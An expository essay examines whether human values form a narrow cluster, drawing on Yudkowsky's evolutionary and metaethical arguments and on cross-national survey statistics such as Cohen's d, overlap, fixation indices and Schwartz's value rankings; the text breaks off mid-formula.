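# Testing whether human values form a narrow cluster when people report their own values unreliably

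## What it means to say that human values are a narrow cluster

The narrow-cluster claim is that human values lie close together. On this view, nearly everyone cares about the same basic things, and people quarrel because their beliefs and circumstances differ. The opposing view is that people differ in their basic values and would still differ if they had the same information. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have long disagreed about how far human beings share the same values. People may not know what they value, so the obvious test, asking them, may be unreliable.

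In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines that Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it is not. Bob may place more weight on human life than Sally does. He may care about exactly what she cares about, but mistakenly believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world. Or he may have absorbed a rule in childhood that he would now reject if he noticed its influence on him. In Yudkowsky's example, neither Bob nor Sally can tell by introspection which explanation is right.

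### Values, norms, attitudes and beliefs

A value is something that a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations, such as honesty or the welfare of their children. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, and someone can obey it for years without caring about what it protects. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable stance towards one particular thing, such as a proposed ban on abortion. A belief, as used here, is a view about how things are, which can be true or false. Bob's opposition to abortion is an attitude, which could come from his values, the norms of his church, his beliefs about fetuses, or any combination of these.

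Philosophers disagree about what a moral judgment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes Jane, who judges that meat-eating is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. On one account, they hold incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. On a rival account, non-cognitivism, a moral judgment is something like a desire or a dislike, not a belief, and Jane's clashes with Eric's. The narrow-cluster claim does not depend on which account is right, because on either one we can ask whether Jane and Eric would still disagree about eating meat if they agreed on every fact about animals.

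People hold a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value for what it brings about. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg gives money as the standard example of an instrumental value, and honesty as something that at least some people value for itself. He treats terminal values, which he calls intrinsic values, as psychological facts that a complete enough analysis of someone's brain could in theory reveal. If so, a person can be wrong about them. Someone who keeps asking herself why she wants a thing will eventually run out of answers. She may have reached a terminal value, or she may just be unable to see further into her own mind.

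Most defenders of the narrow-cluster claim are talking about terminal values. Instrumental values vary, since a herder and a bank clerk must protect different things to feed their children.

### The argument from psychological unity

Yudkowsky's grounds for expecting people to be alike come from genetics. He gives them in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), and they concern complex adaptations: traits such as wings that need many genes working in concert. With the conclusion about possible minds added, the argument runs as follows:

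1. Complex adaptations evolve gene by gene. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, natural selection has little reason to favour B until A is nearly universal.
2. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If an adaptation needs six genes, and a tenth of the population carries each of them independently, then the chance that one individual has the whole set is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.
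3. So machinery with many interdependent parts must rest on genes that almost everyone carries, and every member of the species has some version of it, barring mutations that knock it out.
4. The human brain contains machinery of this kind. Human brains therefore share one design.
5. The space of possible minds is vastly larger than the range of minds that this one design allows. Humans therefore occupy a very small region of it.

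The argument depends heavily on the figure of one in a million. Only one in 100,000 people with one of the six genes also has the other five, so the gene almost never helps its carrier and selection can hardly act on it. On this account, individuals still vary only in small ways, such as one bird having slightly smoother feathers than another. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes. Neither sex can drive the other to extinction, so men and women may differ in emotional makeup where selection pulled them in opposite directions.

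He cites as confirmation the anthropologist Donald E. Brown's list of human universals, which includes humour, storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He also says that people in every known culture use the same facial expressions for joy, fear, disgust and a few other emotions.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as a "tiny little dot" on a map of possible minds. Even if the map includes only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, it contains roughly two to the trillionth power of them. Two artificial intelligences drawn from that space might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

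Phil Goetz, a commenter on that essay, agreed that the space is very large but objected to one of the essay's examples, an enzyme that animals, plants and bacteria share almost unchanged. He argued that the enzyme is a building block and that sharing building blocks does not make the finished things alike, just as every English document contains the word "the" but *Hamlet* is not much like a restaurant menu. The same objection applies to Brown's list, because even if anger, jealousy and promising are universal, people may build very different priorities out of them.

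### From shared brains to shared morality

A shared brain design does not by itself establish a shared morality, and Yudkowsky did not at first claim that it did. In June 2008, a commenter guessed that the essay on psychological unity was meant to support a more or less objective human morality, and Yudkowsky replied that it was not. By August, however, he gave the same evolutionary point as one of his reasons for thinking that human moral disagreements are shallower than they look.

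*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* answers an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Yudkowsky had argued that when Bob calls something wrong, Bob is referring to a standard that his own mind embodies. Chappell objected that if Bob's standard forbids abortion and Sally's permits it, the two are not contradicting each other. Yudkowsky replies that Bob may be wrong about his own standard. Yudkowsky compares the standard to a very short computer program that prints an astronomically long output before it stops. The program fully determines the output, but nobody can tell at a glance what the output will be. Similarly, Bob's morality is a compact specification, and he can make mistakes in working out what it implies.

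The essay describes several such mistakes. If Bob has false beliefs about fetuses, correcting them changes his instrumental values but not his terminal values. If confusion about consciousness shaped his idea of a person, clearing it up would change the terminal values he *states*. His Christian upbringing may sway his judgment, although he regards that influence as illegitimate. Or he may think that God's word settles what is right. Yudkowsky considers this an error about the nature of morality that affects everything else Bob concludes.

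Yudkowsky then imagines what Bob and Sally would say if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Each expects that most humans would come to agree with them if given the same facts and arguments. Sally concedes that she and Bob might still mean different things by "right" and "wrong", because neither can "introspectively report" their own "moral reference frames". They agree to proceed as if they were discussing the same question until someone proves otherwise. Bob adds that if their frames do differ irreconcilably, they are both wrong to think they disagree.

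This admission makes Bob's report that he simply cares more about unborn life poor evidence of a deep difference in values. Sally's confidence that most people would end up agreeing with her is also poor evidence that values are shared. The dialogue adopts the shared frame only as a default, so the frame needs separate support, which in 2008 came mostly from the genetic argument. One commenter asked what empirical data had persuaded Yudkowsky that most moral disputes come from missing information. Yudkowsky answered that he did not claim to be sure at all. He also thought that people fail to separate terminal from instrumental disputes and are quick to demonise their enemies, which would make differences in values look larger than they are.

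In the same reply, he narrowed the claim to what he calls transpersonal values, those that a person would step in to enforce on others. This excludes preferences such as a taste for pepperoni pizza. He expected any real divisions to fall along lines of age, sex and neurological damage, not between Muslims and Christians. Unlike the default, this is a prediction that evidence could count against.

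The psychopath is the hardest case for the default. Yudkowsky holds that even a psychopath shares our moral frame if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill if he learned that his own capacity for caring was damaged. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky would take it only because he already cares. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "damaged", not "missing". That is fair, but it leaves open what to say about someone who lacks the capacity, and Yudkowsky granted that some psychopaths might refuse the pill.

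### Fast selection and different software

Several commenters disputed the genetics. One pointed out that gene B can spread when only 20% of the population carries gene A, provided that B does no harm on its own. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but may still be enough. The two calculations are compatible, because the argument from sexual recombination is very strong for adaptations that need many rare genes at once but weak for those that need two. The same commenter brought up frequency-dependent selection, in which a gene variant helps its carriers while it is rare and harms them once it is common, so it neither dies out nor takes over. Some blood types are an example. Another commenter suspected that human personality types persist in this way, each doing well because the others exist. If he is right, personality types are another exception, alongside the sexes.

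*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They concede that the 50,000 years or so since humans began to leave their ancestral environment were probably too few for new complex adaptations, but argue that minor changes spread quickly. Skeletons from central and northern Europe that are 7,000 to 8,000 years old show no sign of the gene for digesting milk in adulthood, and about 80% of the region's people carry it today. Within forty years, a Russian scientist bred foxes that enjoy human company. Male wolves bond with a mate and help to raise the pups, but male dogs, which descend from wolves that lived some 15,000 years ago, generally do neither.

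The dog and fox cases matter more here than the milk case because what changed in them was something like what the animal cares about. Those changes needed no new organ, only existing machinery turned up or down. But the fox breeder chose which animals would mate, and human populations have had no such breeder. None of these cases is evidence that human groups differ genetically in their values, but they show that having too little time for new machinery to evolve doesn't imply having too little time for any difference that matters.

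Culture is a larger gap in the argument. When asked whether the principle also applies to ideas, Yudkowsky said that it does not, because people can change many parts of an idea or an artefact at once. The genetic argument therefore does not cover the values people learn from one another. A commenter on the August essay pointed out that two computers of the same brand and model have identical hardware, but their owners can install different software on them. Experience may write terminal values into a mind in the same way, perhaps irrevocably.

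### Three senses of "narrow"

"Narrow" is a comparative word, and people who use it of human values have at least three comparisons in mind.

Human values are *narrow among possible minds* if humans differ little from one another compared with all possible minds. This is the dot on Yudkowsky's map. They are *narrow in measured priorities* if people rank and rate values similarly on a given instrument, such as a questionnaire. They are *narrow after reflection* if people would come to hold similar values once they knew more and had thought longer, which is what Bob and Sally each expect.

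Narrowness among possible minds does not imply the other two kinds of narrowness. The commenter with the computers imagined a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object its owner first shows it. If one of these machines is shown a paperclip and an identical one is shown a pencil, they still have the same design, so they occupy the same point in the space of mind designs, but their priorities are opposed. Learning more will not reconcile them, because neither is mistaken about anything. Humans are not something maximizers, and the example proves only that the implication fails.

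One commenter suggested that people may have much the same terminal values but rank them differently, so that those raised in one culture would rather die with honour than live in disgrace and those raised in another would not. This fits with research on morality, where the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports a move towards hybrid accounts in which culture greatly modifies a common biological core. A common core is compatible with wide differences in priorities, so researchers have to measure how wide those differences are.

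Either of the remaining two senses can also be true without the other. People might give similar answers today because they all repeat what their neighbours approve of, then diverge once they think for themselves. Or their answers might differ today and converge later.

The best-known rival to the narrow-cluster claim is descriptive moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines this as the empirical thesis that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. It is separate from the philosophical thesis that moral truth is relative to a group. Many people think that anthropologists have established the descriptive thesis, but critics have raised empirical and philosophical objections to it. In the 1950s, the philosophers Richard Brandt and John Ladd did their own studies of the moralities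 of other cultures.

The thesis that societies disagree deeply about values can be true even if human values are narrow compared with those of all possible minds, because a few deep disagreements would barely widen the cluster on that scale. It conflicts with the claim that human values are narrow after reflection only if the disagreements would survive reflection. It most directly challenges the claim that people's measured priorities are narrow, but even there it covers only differences between societies, and differences between neighbours also widen the cluster.

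Each sense needs different evidence. Genetics, brain anatomy and comparisons with other animals or machines are relevant to whether human values are narrow among possible minds. Surveys of humans provide little evidence about this, because they sample only human minds. For this reason, this claim of narrowness is the safest of the three and the least informative about human quarrels. One commenter wrote that the human region is small but is "an area and not a single point", and that even tiny differences could matter to a very powerful AI.

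Researchers use questionnaires, records of what people choose, and ethnography to study whether measured priorities form a narrow cluster. Any finding is specific to the instrument that produced it, and an instrument can fail to separate values from beliefs.

Narrowness after reflection is the hardest to test, because nobody has observed a fully informed person. Researchers can give people facts, arguments and time, and see which way their values shift, but they must also decide how much agreement would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* grants that convergence need not be unanimous but suggests that, under ideal conditions, it should leave room for only minimal dissent. The ideal conditions are also hard to specify. Chappell, replying to Yudkowsky, noted that some people may be immune to argument, so a person's judgment could still be wrong after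 hearing all the facts.

### Trait, score and spread

Psychologists who measure values assume that each person has an underlying trait, such as how much they care about loyalty. Researchers can't observe the trait directly, so they rely on a score, such as the answer to a question on a scale from 1 to 7 or the average of several such answers.

Variance measures how spread out scores are, by averaging their squared distances from the mean. If five people score 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, the squared distances are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the variance is 8/5, or 1.6. Whether 1.6 is narrow depends on what it is compared with.

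Some of the spread will be noise. People misread questions, or answer differently after a bad night. The usual model treats a score as the sum of a true score and a random error, and if the error has nothing to do with the trait, the variances add up as well:

variance of scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability is the share of the total that is not error:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of scores

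With a reliability of 0.75, only 1.2 of the 1.6 in the example reflects real differences between the five people, and the other 0.4 is noise. An unreliable questionnaire therefore makes a population look more varied than it is.

A measure is valid if its scores reflect the trait the researcher means to measure. Questions about honesty might instead record how much people want to *seem* honest. The answers could be steady from month to month, and so highly reliable, without being a valid measure of honesty. Such errors can make a population look more or less uniform than it is. If everyone wants to seem honest, for example, it will look more uniform.

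In a disputed cross-cultural study, researchers presented a standard set of cases to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. They found that the weight people gave to a wrongdoer's intentions varied substantially, and was sometimes zero. A Cognition and Culture commentary, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, quotes this result and asks what, if anything, it shows about moral judgment across cultures. The differences in people's answers could reflect differences in their moral judgment or something else that the cases picked up.

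## How the spread of values is measured

Even if people's answers reflect their values, whether those answers form a narrow cluster can depend on which values a researcher compares, how the researcher measures the distance between people or groups, and what the researcher compares that distance with. People mostly agree that family is important but divide sharply over abortion, so the choice of questions can make humanity look united or split. A half-point gap between two groups is small relative to a ten-point scale, but large if nearly everyone within each group gives the same answer.

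### Two groups and one variable

One common yardstick is how much people differ within a group. The total variance of a score is the variance between groups plus the variance within them, which gives the between-group share, also known as the intraclass correlation:

between-group share = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If two countries of equal size have average answers of 4 and 6, and the variance within each is 3, the overall mean is 5. Each country's mean is one point from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is 1. The total variance is therefore 4, of which one quarter is between countries and three quarters is among people in the same country.

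Psychologists comparing two groups more often use Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between the means in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance):

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within groups

In the example, d is 2/√3, or about 1.15. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, d also fixes the overlap coefficient, the share of the two distributions that coincides:

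overlap = 2Φ(−|d|/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The two curves cross halfway between their means, at a distance of |d|/2 from each. The overlap consists of one tail from each curve, each with an area of Φ(−|d|/2). A d of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92%, a d of 0.5 gives 80%, and a d of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, still gives 69%.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argue that psychologists report differences between groups and neglect this overlap. In one of their examples, 911 Yemenis trusted science more on average than 2,202 Americans did, but d was only 0.51 and the overlap was 80%. If the two populations had the same average, a gap of this size would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With samples this large, even a small gap will pass a significance test, which can show that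 a gap is unlikely to be zero but not that it is large.

The way researchers graph their results also affects how similar groups seem. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people simulated data for two groups that overlapped by 80%. Those who saw two overlapping curves judged the groups to be 78% similar on average, compared with 65% for those who saw a bar chart of the means.

### Sixty countries compared

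The main analysis covers 22 variables from the sixth round of the World Values Survey, with responses from 86,272 people in 60 countries. Ten of the variables are broad values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, security and stimulation, each measured by one question. Respondents read a description of a person, for example someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much that person is like them. The other twelve variables are mostly attitudes or beliefs rather than values. They include trust in strangers, trust in science, position on the political left or right, and views on whether abortion or wife-beating is justifiable.

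Hanel and colleagues compared all 1,770 pairs of countries on each variable. The average d was 0.39 and the average overlap was 84%. Overlap was even higher when people were grouped in other ways, at about 90% between religious denominations, 96% between groups that differed in income, education or age, and 97% between women and men. A second analysis, of 54,082 people in 29 European countries, gave similar results.

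Some countries differ much more than the averages indicate. When people rated how justifiable homosexuality, abortion and similar matters are from 1 to 10, Pakistanis averaged 1.63 and the Dutch 6.69, with an overlap of 6%. On violence, including domestic violence, the widest gap was between Rwanda and Sweden. Rwandans averaged 4.50, while at least half of the Swedes chose the lowest possible score, and the overlap was 28%.

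Both d and the overlap coefficient depend on the spread within groups. If people in each of two countries agree closely among themselves, even a slight difference between the countries produces a large d and a small overlap. Hanel and colleagues therefore add a measure that ignores the spread, the absolute effect. It uses medians, the middle answers when all the answers stand in order:

absolute effect = 100 × (median of group A − median of group B) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

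The researchers wanted an absolute measure because d and overlap can make two countries look deeply divided even when people in both lean the same way. On trust in science, the median score was 6.33 out of 10 in India and 9.67 in Libya, both on the trusting side of the scale, as in the other 58 countries. Yet d between the two is 1.60 and the overlap is only 42%. The absolute effect is 37%, compared with an average of 14% across all variables and pairs of countries.

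Two groups count as more different than similar only if their overlap is below 50% and the absolute effect is above 50%. Of 41,821 comparisons, 274 met both conditions, all of them between countries. Pakistan and the Netherlands qualify on sexual morality, with an absolute effect of 67%. Rwanda and Sweden do not qualify on violence, where their absolute effect is 41%, so their case remains undetermined.

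This rule makes it hard for groups to count as different. The overlap falls below 50% only once d exceeds 1.35, far above the conventional threshold for a large effect. Random error in people's answers also increases the spread within groups, which lowers d and raises the overlap. The absolute effect depends on where a questionnaire's designers put the ends of the scale. If they add extreme options that nobody chooses, the absolute effect shrinks even though people's values have not changed.

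The absolute effect is also a coarse measure when a variable rests on a single question with six possible answers, because medians then tend to move by whole points, each 20% of the scale. For example, women's and men's average ratings of stimulation, the wish for an exciting life, differed by only 0.38 of a point, or about 8% of the scale. But their medians were 4 and 3, so the absolute effect was 20%.

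The choice of groups also changes the result. Hanel and colleagues used figures from an earlier study of moral concerns among 21,933 liberals and 4,128 conservatives, most of them American. The two groups' scores overlapped by 37% on concern with purity (d = 1.81) and by 67% on concern with harm. Most pairs of countries are closer than these two groups on most of the 22 variables.

### Small gaps that add up

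An average overlap of 84% on each variable does not mean that two countries overlap by 84% once a researcher considers all the variables together. Imagine two countries that differ by d = 0.39 on each of 22 independent variables. Distances along independent directions combine as in Pythagoras's theorem:

joint distance = √(22 × 0.39²) = 0.39 × √22 ≈ 1.83

joint overlap = 2Φ(−1.83/2) ≈ 36%

Someone who guessed a person's country from one of these variables, by picking the country with the nearer average, would be right 58% of the time. With all 22 variables, the guess would be right 82% of the time, because each variable adds a little information.

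For two groups of equal size, the between-group share equals d²/(d² + 4), which is 3.7% when d is 0.39. Adding up the variances over 22 such variables multiplies the parts between and within countries by the same number, so the share stays at 3.7%. In these imaginary data, over 96% of the variation is among people from the same country, yet someone who saw a person's answers on all 22 variables could usually tell which country that person came from. This is possible because the between-group share reflects how much of the variation goes with country, while the joint overlap reflects how well the answers together identify a person's country.

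Real variables are correlated, so the example only illustrates how groups can be similar on each variable and still be separable. People who accept divorce are more likely to accept abortion, so asking about both adds less information than asking two independent questions would. If every pair of the 22 variables had a correlation of 0.2, and one country scored higher on all of them, the joint distance would be 0.80 and the joint overlap 69%. Correlation can also increase the distance between groups if the countries differ in a combination of answers that is rare within either country.

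The narrow-cluster claim can still be true even if someone's country can be identified from their values. Twenty-two slight differences in what people care about may together be enough to identify it.

### Cultural distance

Comparing countries' averages also hides how much people within each country differ. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Brazil and Turkey, which score 38 and 37 on a widely used scale of individualism, even though Brazilians vary more among themselves in their beliefs and values than Turks do.

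Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, make a similar complaint about the use of country averages in research on Schwartz's values. If half of a population puts tradition first and the other half puts excitement first, the average describes someone who moderately likes both, and who may not exist. They instead match each respondent's ranking of the ten values to one of ten ideal types, leave poor matches unclassified, and compare how common each type is across countries.

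Muthukrishna and colleagues also compare whole distributions. They borrow the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure how far two populations differ in the frequency of gene variants, and they put survey questions in the place of genes and answers in the place of variants. For one question, the index is:

fixation index = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the two populations combined give different answers. H_G is the same chance when both come from the same population. If half of each population answers yes, both chances are 1/2 and the index is 0. If everyone in one population answers yes and everyone in the other answers no, H_G is 0 and the index is 1.

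If a third of one population and two thirds of another, equally large one answer yes, H_T is 1/2, H_G is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the index is 1/9, or about 0.11. The index is the share of variation in categorical answers that lies between groups. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes its baseline as people learning from one another across the whole population, without barriers between groups.

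Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over many questions to get an overall cultural distance between countries. They used answers that the World Values Survey gathered from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. People in some countries are more likely to choose the ends of a scale, so the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important", and did the same at the negative end. As a result, their distances reflect opposed answers but not differences of degree.

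| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |
| Qatar | 0.176 | 0.262 |

Every country is less than 0.3 from both the United States and China, on a scale that runs to 1. Muthukrishna and colleagues read this as consistent with earlier evidence that people in different cultures are more alike than different. But they add that small differences can matter a great deal, as do the 4% of our genes that separate us from chimpanzees.

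The numbers also look small partly because the index grows with the square of the gap between populations. In the example that gave 0.11, one-third of people in one country hold a view that two-thirds hold in the other, so the two countries would vote opposite ways in a referendum. The distance between the United States and Japan is about the same. That distance is an average across questions, so it could come from moderate gaps on most of them or from large gaps on a few and agreement on the rest.

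Values also vary within countries. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two regions of India typically differ about as much as the United States and Japan do.

When Muthukrishna and colleagues dropped half of the questions at random, these distances from the United States changed by only about 0.013 and correlated at 0.95 with the originals. But a random half of the questions has the same slant as the full set, so this test can't rule out bias in the survey's choice of questions, which they acknowledge is possible.

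The same values look widely spread when cultural differences between groups are compared with genetic ones. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compares cultural fixation indices with genetic ones and finds the cultural indices about ten times higher, so people from different groups are much more distinct in their answers and customs than in their genes. The spread could also be judged by how people treat one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites work by Handley and Mathew on four pastoralist groups in Kenya, where greater cultural distance predicted less cooperation between groups.

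### One cluster or several

The comparisons so far start from groups that already exist, such as countries. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, start from the answers and look for the groups. They give each person a position based on about 200 survey questions, and define antagonism as the average squared distance between two people drawn at random. Then they divide each society into the groups that leave as little antagonism as possible inside them:

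reduction in antagonism = (antagonism in the whole society − average antagonism within groups) / antagonism in the whole society

This is again a between-group share, but now the researchers choose the groups to make it as large as possible. They first condense the questions into principal components, new axes that each combine many questions and capture as much of the variation as possible, the largest part first. The k-means algorithm then places two centres, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes groups. Desmet and colleagues ran it 1,000 times from different starting points for each country and kept the best division.

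With two components and two groups, the antagonism fell by an average of 41.5% across 81 countries. Dividing people by identity reduced it much less: 13.4% for religion, 9.0% for political party, 4.4% for income, 3.4% for ethnicity and 1.3% for gender. So these identities only loosely match how people group by their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two groups differed by an average of only 0.024 on the importance of family, but by 0.204 on the importance of religion and 0.173 on homosexuality.

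The reduction depends heavily on how many components the researchers keep. It averaged 68.5% with one component and was 6.8% with 75, which retain nearly all the variation. The reduction is smaller with more components because two people on the same side of the main divide still disagree about most other things.

These reductions do not show that a society consists of two separate clusters. K-means splits any data into two groups if the researcher asks for two. If people's scores on the first component formed a single bell curve, splitting it at the mean would still remove 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. The average of 68.5% is only slightly higher, so a typical country's scores fit one elongated cloud nearly as well as two clumps. Thailand's 84.7% is further from 64% and may reflect a real divide, although a lopsided curve can also raise the figure.

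Pooling distant countries gives a different result. Desmet and colleagues combined respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and had the algorithm sort them into three groups without using nationality. One group contained 96.5% of the Chinese, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans, and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Most of the remaining Americans were grouped with the Zimbabweans. Standard tests for the best number of clusters pointed to three or four.

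This is a real-data example of the joint separability that the 22 imaginary variables illustrated. However, many of the questions are about things like sports club membership or the fairness of election officials, so some of the separation may come from different institutions and circumstances rather than values. The three countries are also on three continents, and people from countries in between might fill the gaps.

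### The dimensions on which people do not vary

All these statistics compare people with other people, so they cannot test whether humans occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, as Yudkowsky implies by drawing them as a tiny dot on his map of that space.

Some critics think the map is misleading because it leads people to compare volumes. Data with many dimensions rarely fill the space available to them. For example, a photograph contains millions of pixels, but almost no arrangement of pixels looks like a face, and photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The intrinsic dimension of such data is the number of independent directions in which they actually vary. If real minds also lie on a thin sheet within the space of conceivable minds, we can infer little about how alike humans are from the tiny fraction of the whole volume they occupy.

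Defenders of the map can accept this and restate their claim. Suppose that minds have 40 intrinsic dimensions, and that humans are the same on 37 of them and vary on 3. Humans would then form a narrow cluster, like cars of one model in different colours, and the claim would not depend on volume. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has counted the dimensions of possible minds, and if there were 40 million, it would be absurd to claim that humans vary on only 3.

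The critics also doubt that a mind's design determines its position as much as the map implies. Engineers have produced humanlike behaviour in neural networks by training them on human data, without copying all the peculiarities of the brain. If experience matters that much, some of what humans share may come from growing up in similar conditions, and people who grew up in very different conditions might not share it.

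According to the restated claim, value surveys mainly cover the few dimensions on which humans vary. Researchers have little reason to ask whether respondents would like their own children to suffer, because a question with a unanimous answer does not help them tell people apart. So answers can vary widely even if people share a large core of values that the questions don't cover. The average distance between countries also depends on how many uncontroversial questions a survey includes. If Muthukrishna and colleagues had doubled the length of their list by adding questions that nearly everyone answers alike, every distance in the table would have fallen by about half.

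## What value surveys across countries have found

The choice of questions affects how alike people look, so researchers need a principle for choosing them. Shalom Schwartz, whose ten values were used in the comparison of sixty countries, started from three problems that he thinks every human group faces: people have bodily needs, they must coordinate with one another, and the group must survive. He treats values as the goals people adopt in response. His questionnaires have provided much of the evidence that people in most countries rank their values in nearly the same order. Surveys that ask about sex, religion, family life and manners have found larger differences between countries, and some of those differences have grown.

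### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) sits beside benevolence (concern for the people one deals with regularly). Then come conformity (not upsetting others or breaking rules), tradition (respect for inherited customs and religion) and security, followed by power (status and control over others) and achievement (success by society's standards). Hedonism, stimulation (novelty) and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) lead back to universalism.

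Neighbouring values tend to support each other. Keeping the religious customs of a village usually pleases the other villagers too, so it serves both tradition and conformity. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when a man gives up a promotion so that a colleague can have it. Schwartz reduces these conflicts to two dimensions. One sets universalism and benevolence against power and achievement. The other sets self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition.

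Schwartz later divided the same circle more finely, into nineteen values. He split conformity, for example, into obeying rules and avoiding offence to other people. The theory doesn't depend on the number of values, because he regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as coarsely or finely as they need.

If the theory is right, anything that correlates with one value should correlate in a predictable way with all the others. For example, if young people care more than old people about stimulation, that gap should shrink with each step around the circle in either direction and reverse on the far side, where old people should care more about security, conformity and tradition. Researchers have found roughly this circular structure in most of the countries studied, but in a pooled analysis of 318 studies, two of eight clusters of countries did not fit it. One of those two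 clusters consisted of Eastern European surveys.

People can share the same circle of values and still have different priorities. Everyone might feel the same conflict between obedience and independence, yet some might nearly always obey and others nearly always go their own way. The circle describes only which values conflict, so people's ratings are needed to find out which values they put first.

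Schwartz has used two main questionnaires to collect those ratings. The older one, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 single values, each with a short explanation. For example, "equality" is explained as equal opportunity for all. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and his colleagues consider this abstract task unsuitable for some of the world's population. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents instead compare themselves with portraits of people, as in the World Values Survey. One portrait describes someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in her own original way.

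Researchers then usually centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If Ana rates freedom 7 and wealth 5, and Ben rates them 5 and 3, both get scores of 1 and −1, and so the same priorities. Centring removes differences in how generously people use the scale. It would also remove a real difference if Ana cared more about everything than Ben did.

### The common ranking

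In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for agreement between cultures, whereas researchers had mostly looked for differences. They used the Schwartz Value Survey with three sets of samples: at least roughly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average and power ranked last. Self-direction and universalism ranked just behind benevolence, and tradition and stimulation were near the bottom.

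They then correlated each nation's ratings of the ten values with the average ratings from the other nations. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.92 for the 13 adult samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, and 83% of all samples had a correlation of at least 0.80.

The ranking does not depend much on which values the questionnaire lists. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each of the ten values into two halves, twenty times, and compared the resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.82 after a correction for the halves being shorter than the full questionnaire. The ranking also changed little when they counted each region of the world equally instead of each nation.

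Even when the correlation is high, groups can differ in ways that people would notice. The table compares centred ratings for two groups that Schwartz and Bardi examined closely, teachers in Singapore and students in the United States, with the international averages for teachers and students.

| Value | Teachers, 56 nations | Teachers, Singapore | Students, 54 nations | Students, United States |
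|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.68 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.45 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.41 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.25 | 4.71 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.17 | 4.56 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.41 | 2.91 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Tradition | 3.02 | 3.58 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Stimulation | 2.92 | 2.78 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
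| Power | 2.38 | 2.47 | 2.39 | 2.67 |

The Singaporean teachers' and American students' ratings both correlate at 0.89 with those of the other nations. Yet the Singaporean teachers put security first, and they rate self-direction 1.5 standard deviations below the average for teachers, measured across national samples. The American students rate universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the average for students and achievement 1.7 above it. Benevolence is at or near the top almost everywhere, so the American students' putting it first doesn't show that they are unusually kind. They differ from other students in giving less weight to strangers and more to success and pleasure.

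The correlations are high partly because the ten values themselves are so far apart. Suppose that each nation's rating of a value is the international average plus a national deviation unrelated to it. Then:

expected correlation = √(variance between values / (variance between values + variance between nations))

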